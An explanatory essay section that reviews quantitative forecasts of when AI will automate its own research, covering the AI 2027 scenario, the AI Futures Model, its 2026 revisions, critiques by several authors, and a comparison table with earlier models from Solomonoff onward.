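The best-known combined forecast came with a scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent during 2027. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. A detailed scenario is also much less likely to come true than the trend it illustrates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the team, puts the chance of an AI having the goals they described at perhaps 10% or 20%, because any specific guess would be unlikely.

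The first half of the forecasts behind the story predicted the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI able to do the work of a company's entire programming staff if every programmer were as good as the best, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. One version extended the trend in METR's time horizons to a length that the forecasters thought sufficient, allowing for AI speeding up research along the way.

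The second half covered progress from there to superintelligence. For each step, the team estimated how long people would need without AI, then divided by the speed-up from AI. Suppose a step would take people four years, and AI speeds up the work 5-fold at the start and 20-fold by the end. If the speed-up grows by the same percentage with each equal portion of the work, the step takes just over five months. The human-only times are guesses about research that nobody has done, so the short timelines calculated from them are no more reliable than those guesses.

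Critics concentrated on the time-horizon curve. The blogger titotal argued in 2025 that the faster-than-exponential version largely assumes its conclusion. If the next doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 45 months, and the horizon then becomes infinite. That date is the same whether the horizon starts at one hour or one second, so the ability of present AI, the best-measured input, affects only when the curve passes a given finite level.

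The team answers that the curve must eventually bend upwards if AI comes to match people at every task, as Kwa and colleagues had noted. That is a sound reason to expect a bend at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or how sharp it is. With median inputs, the model's date for the superhuman coder was January 2027 on the faster curve and September 2028 on an ordinary exponential.

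A more important problem was that the team had unknowingly assumed that software progress never gets harder, so that a permanent doubling of research speed would permanently double the growth rate. In the notation of the earlier sections, they had set β to zero, as Solomonoff did in 1985.

### The AI Futures Model

The same group, now the AI Futures Project, published a replacement at the end of December 2025. It has three stages:

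1. AI becomes an *automated coder*, which can replace all of a leading company's programmers. The date comes from extending time horizons against effective compute, with growth in chips and staff expected to slow.
2. AI becomes a *superhuman AI researcher*, which makes the remaining human researchers obsolete. For this it needs "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.
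3. AI improves itself until it is far better than the best people at nearly everything, or until progress fizzles out for want of computing.

Research taste is the new element. Once coding is automatic, more programming helps less and less because the supply of chips limits experiments, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. In the third stage, taste alone can keep progress accelerating if it improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, taste doesn't improve fast enough, and each doubling of the speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

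With Lifland's inputs, the superhuman coder arrives at the end of 2031, about five years later than in the *AI 2027* model. The AI Futures Project attributes roughly two of those years to a smaller effect from early automation, partly because the earlier model had overlooked the diminishing returns and partly because it had a bug. Slower growth in chips and staff, the need for experiments, and revised estimates of other inputs account for about a year each. The change came almost entirely from correcting the model rather than from new evidence about AI, which suggests how uncertain the earlier date had been.

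The forecast still depends on the assumed curve. Kokotajlo's preferred version gave 2029 for the automated coder. An ordinary exponential gave 2034 with his other inputs unchanged, or 2030 if horizons kept doubling every four months. The forecast also depends on judgement, since the same equations gave a median of late 2029 with Kokotajlo's inputs and late 2030 with Lifland's. Lifland then moved his forecast to 2032 to allow for mistakes and shortages of data that the model leaves out. They acknowledge that only some inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses, and anyone can enter different ones on the project's website.

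Some critics thought the AI Futures Model too elaborate to check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, and in most runs research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. So a forecast of fast progress doesn't depend on the larger model's added complexity. But both models extrapolate the same trends in computing and software, so both will be wrong if those trends break.

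### The revisions of 2026

The project updated its forecasts three times in 2026.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

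AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives mostly empirical reasons for the April revision. New models had longer time horizons, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon needed for an automated coder (at 80% success) from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change is a judgement about what a given time horizon implies about a model's ability, which horizon data could not have settled.

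In August the AI Futures Project conceded that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It added company revenue and "coding uplift" (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers) as other ways to set that level. Kokotajlo estimated present uplift at 2, which is 1 more than a programmer's unaided speed of 1. He thought this excess doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20, an excess of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If present uplift is 1.04, the lowest value he considered, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

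All three methods gave similar dates, which gave Kokotajlo some confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They admit they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simple uplift model before choosing his uplift figures.

The forecasts since August are also explicitly conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so a government halt would not count against them. This makes them clearer, but harder to test if anyone slows development.

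The group also checked its own scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's year of runaway progress would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August the estimated pace was 70–90%.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted the twofold speed-up in METR's November report on Anthropic into a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's inputs had implied a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

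The team kept the model but discarded every simulation that didn't match the new figure. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median was later when simulations also had to show a smaller speed-up in May. Simpler extrapolations, such as those of research taste or Anthropic's own automation figures, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and estimated a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

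Discarding runs is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model's structure is right. But fewer than 400 of Kokotajlo's 10,000 runs would have remained, and those had the most extreme inputs. If the model missed the speed-up because its equations leave something out, the remaining runs match November for the wrong reasons and may be badly wrong about February. The team looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

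Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI accounts for all of the apparent speed-up. He argues that Anthropic has probably given its researchers far more computing for experiments, since a company should do that when its staff become more productive. Doubling that computing relative to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. He also distrusts staff reports of large personal speed-ups. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of them than give up its best models. OpenAI researchers' answers to a similar question imply a speed-up of 1.3 times, enough to raise overall progress by about 10–12%.

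Together, Tadepalli's two effects make progress about 1.4 times as fast, near the bottom of the range METR considered plausible. He expects AI's true contribution to be somewhat higher than the OpenAI figure implies. His strongest point is about computing, because METR ruled out faster growth in training runs as the main cause but did not rule out experiments.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) strongly revised his view of how soon AI will do all the research, but only moderately revised his view that progress will then keep accelerating. Readers tended to merge these two conclusions. In an earlier version of the article, he argued that a twofold speed-up rules out the most severe shortages of computing, but that a shortage could still appear later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%,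 which is fairly close to the team's own view but far from its forecasts in the spring.

### The later models beside Solomonoff's

| Model | Treats as given | Calculates | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff, 1985 | A theory of problem solving, the price of a brain, a fixed budget | Time from the first machine researchers to infinity | Diminishing returns, delays, rising budgets |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The brain's computing power, a doubling time for hardware | The year a supercomputer matches a brain | Training, feedback |
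| Cotra, 2020 | Computing needed for training; trends in price, spending and software | The chance that training is affordable by each year | The effect of AI on those trends |
| Davidson, 2023 | The training requirement, the gap between partial and full automation | The date and length of the transition | New methods that change the requirement |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Fully automated AI research, a fixed stock of chips | How much progress fits into a year | When automation arrives |
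| *AI 2027* forecasts, 2025 | The horizon of a superhuman coder, the shape of its curve, human-only research times | Dates from coder to superintelligence | Computing for experiments, growth in chips after automation |
| AI Futures Model, 2025 | The level of an automated coder, how fast research taste improves | Dates for each stage | Automated chip research, shortages of data |

The later rows have no counterpart to Solomonoff's theory of problem solving, which accounted for most of the uncertainty in his dates. Modellers in the 2020s had an advantage over those in 1985 because they could watch AI improve year by year and assume that whatever was producing the improvement would continue. Because of that assumption, a missing idea, the obstacle Solomonoff worried about most, would appear in their models only as an unexplained slowdown.

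In his equations, he counted machine researchers and assumed that what they could do for computing they could do for science generally. The AI Futures Model retains a form of this simplification. It separates coding from research taste, but the AI Futures Project calls the model's conversion of research ability into general ability very rough. Tadepalli objects to this step because a machine might be better than anyone at AI research and still lack the data to become a good lawyer or biologist. METR's measurements at Anthropic provide no evidence either way.
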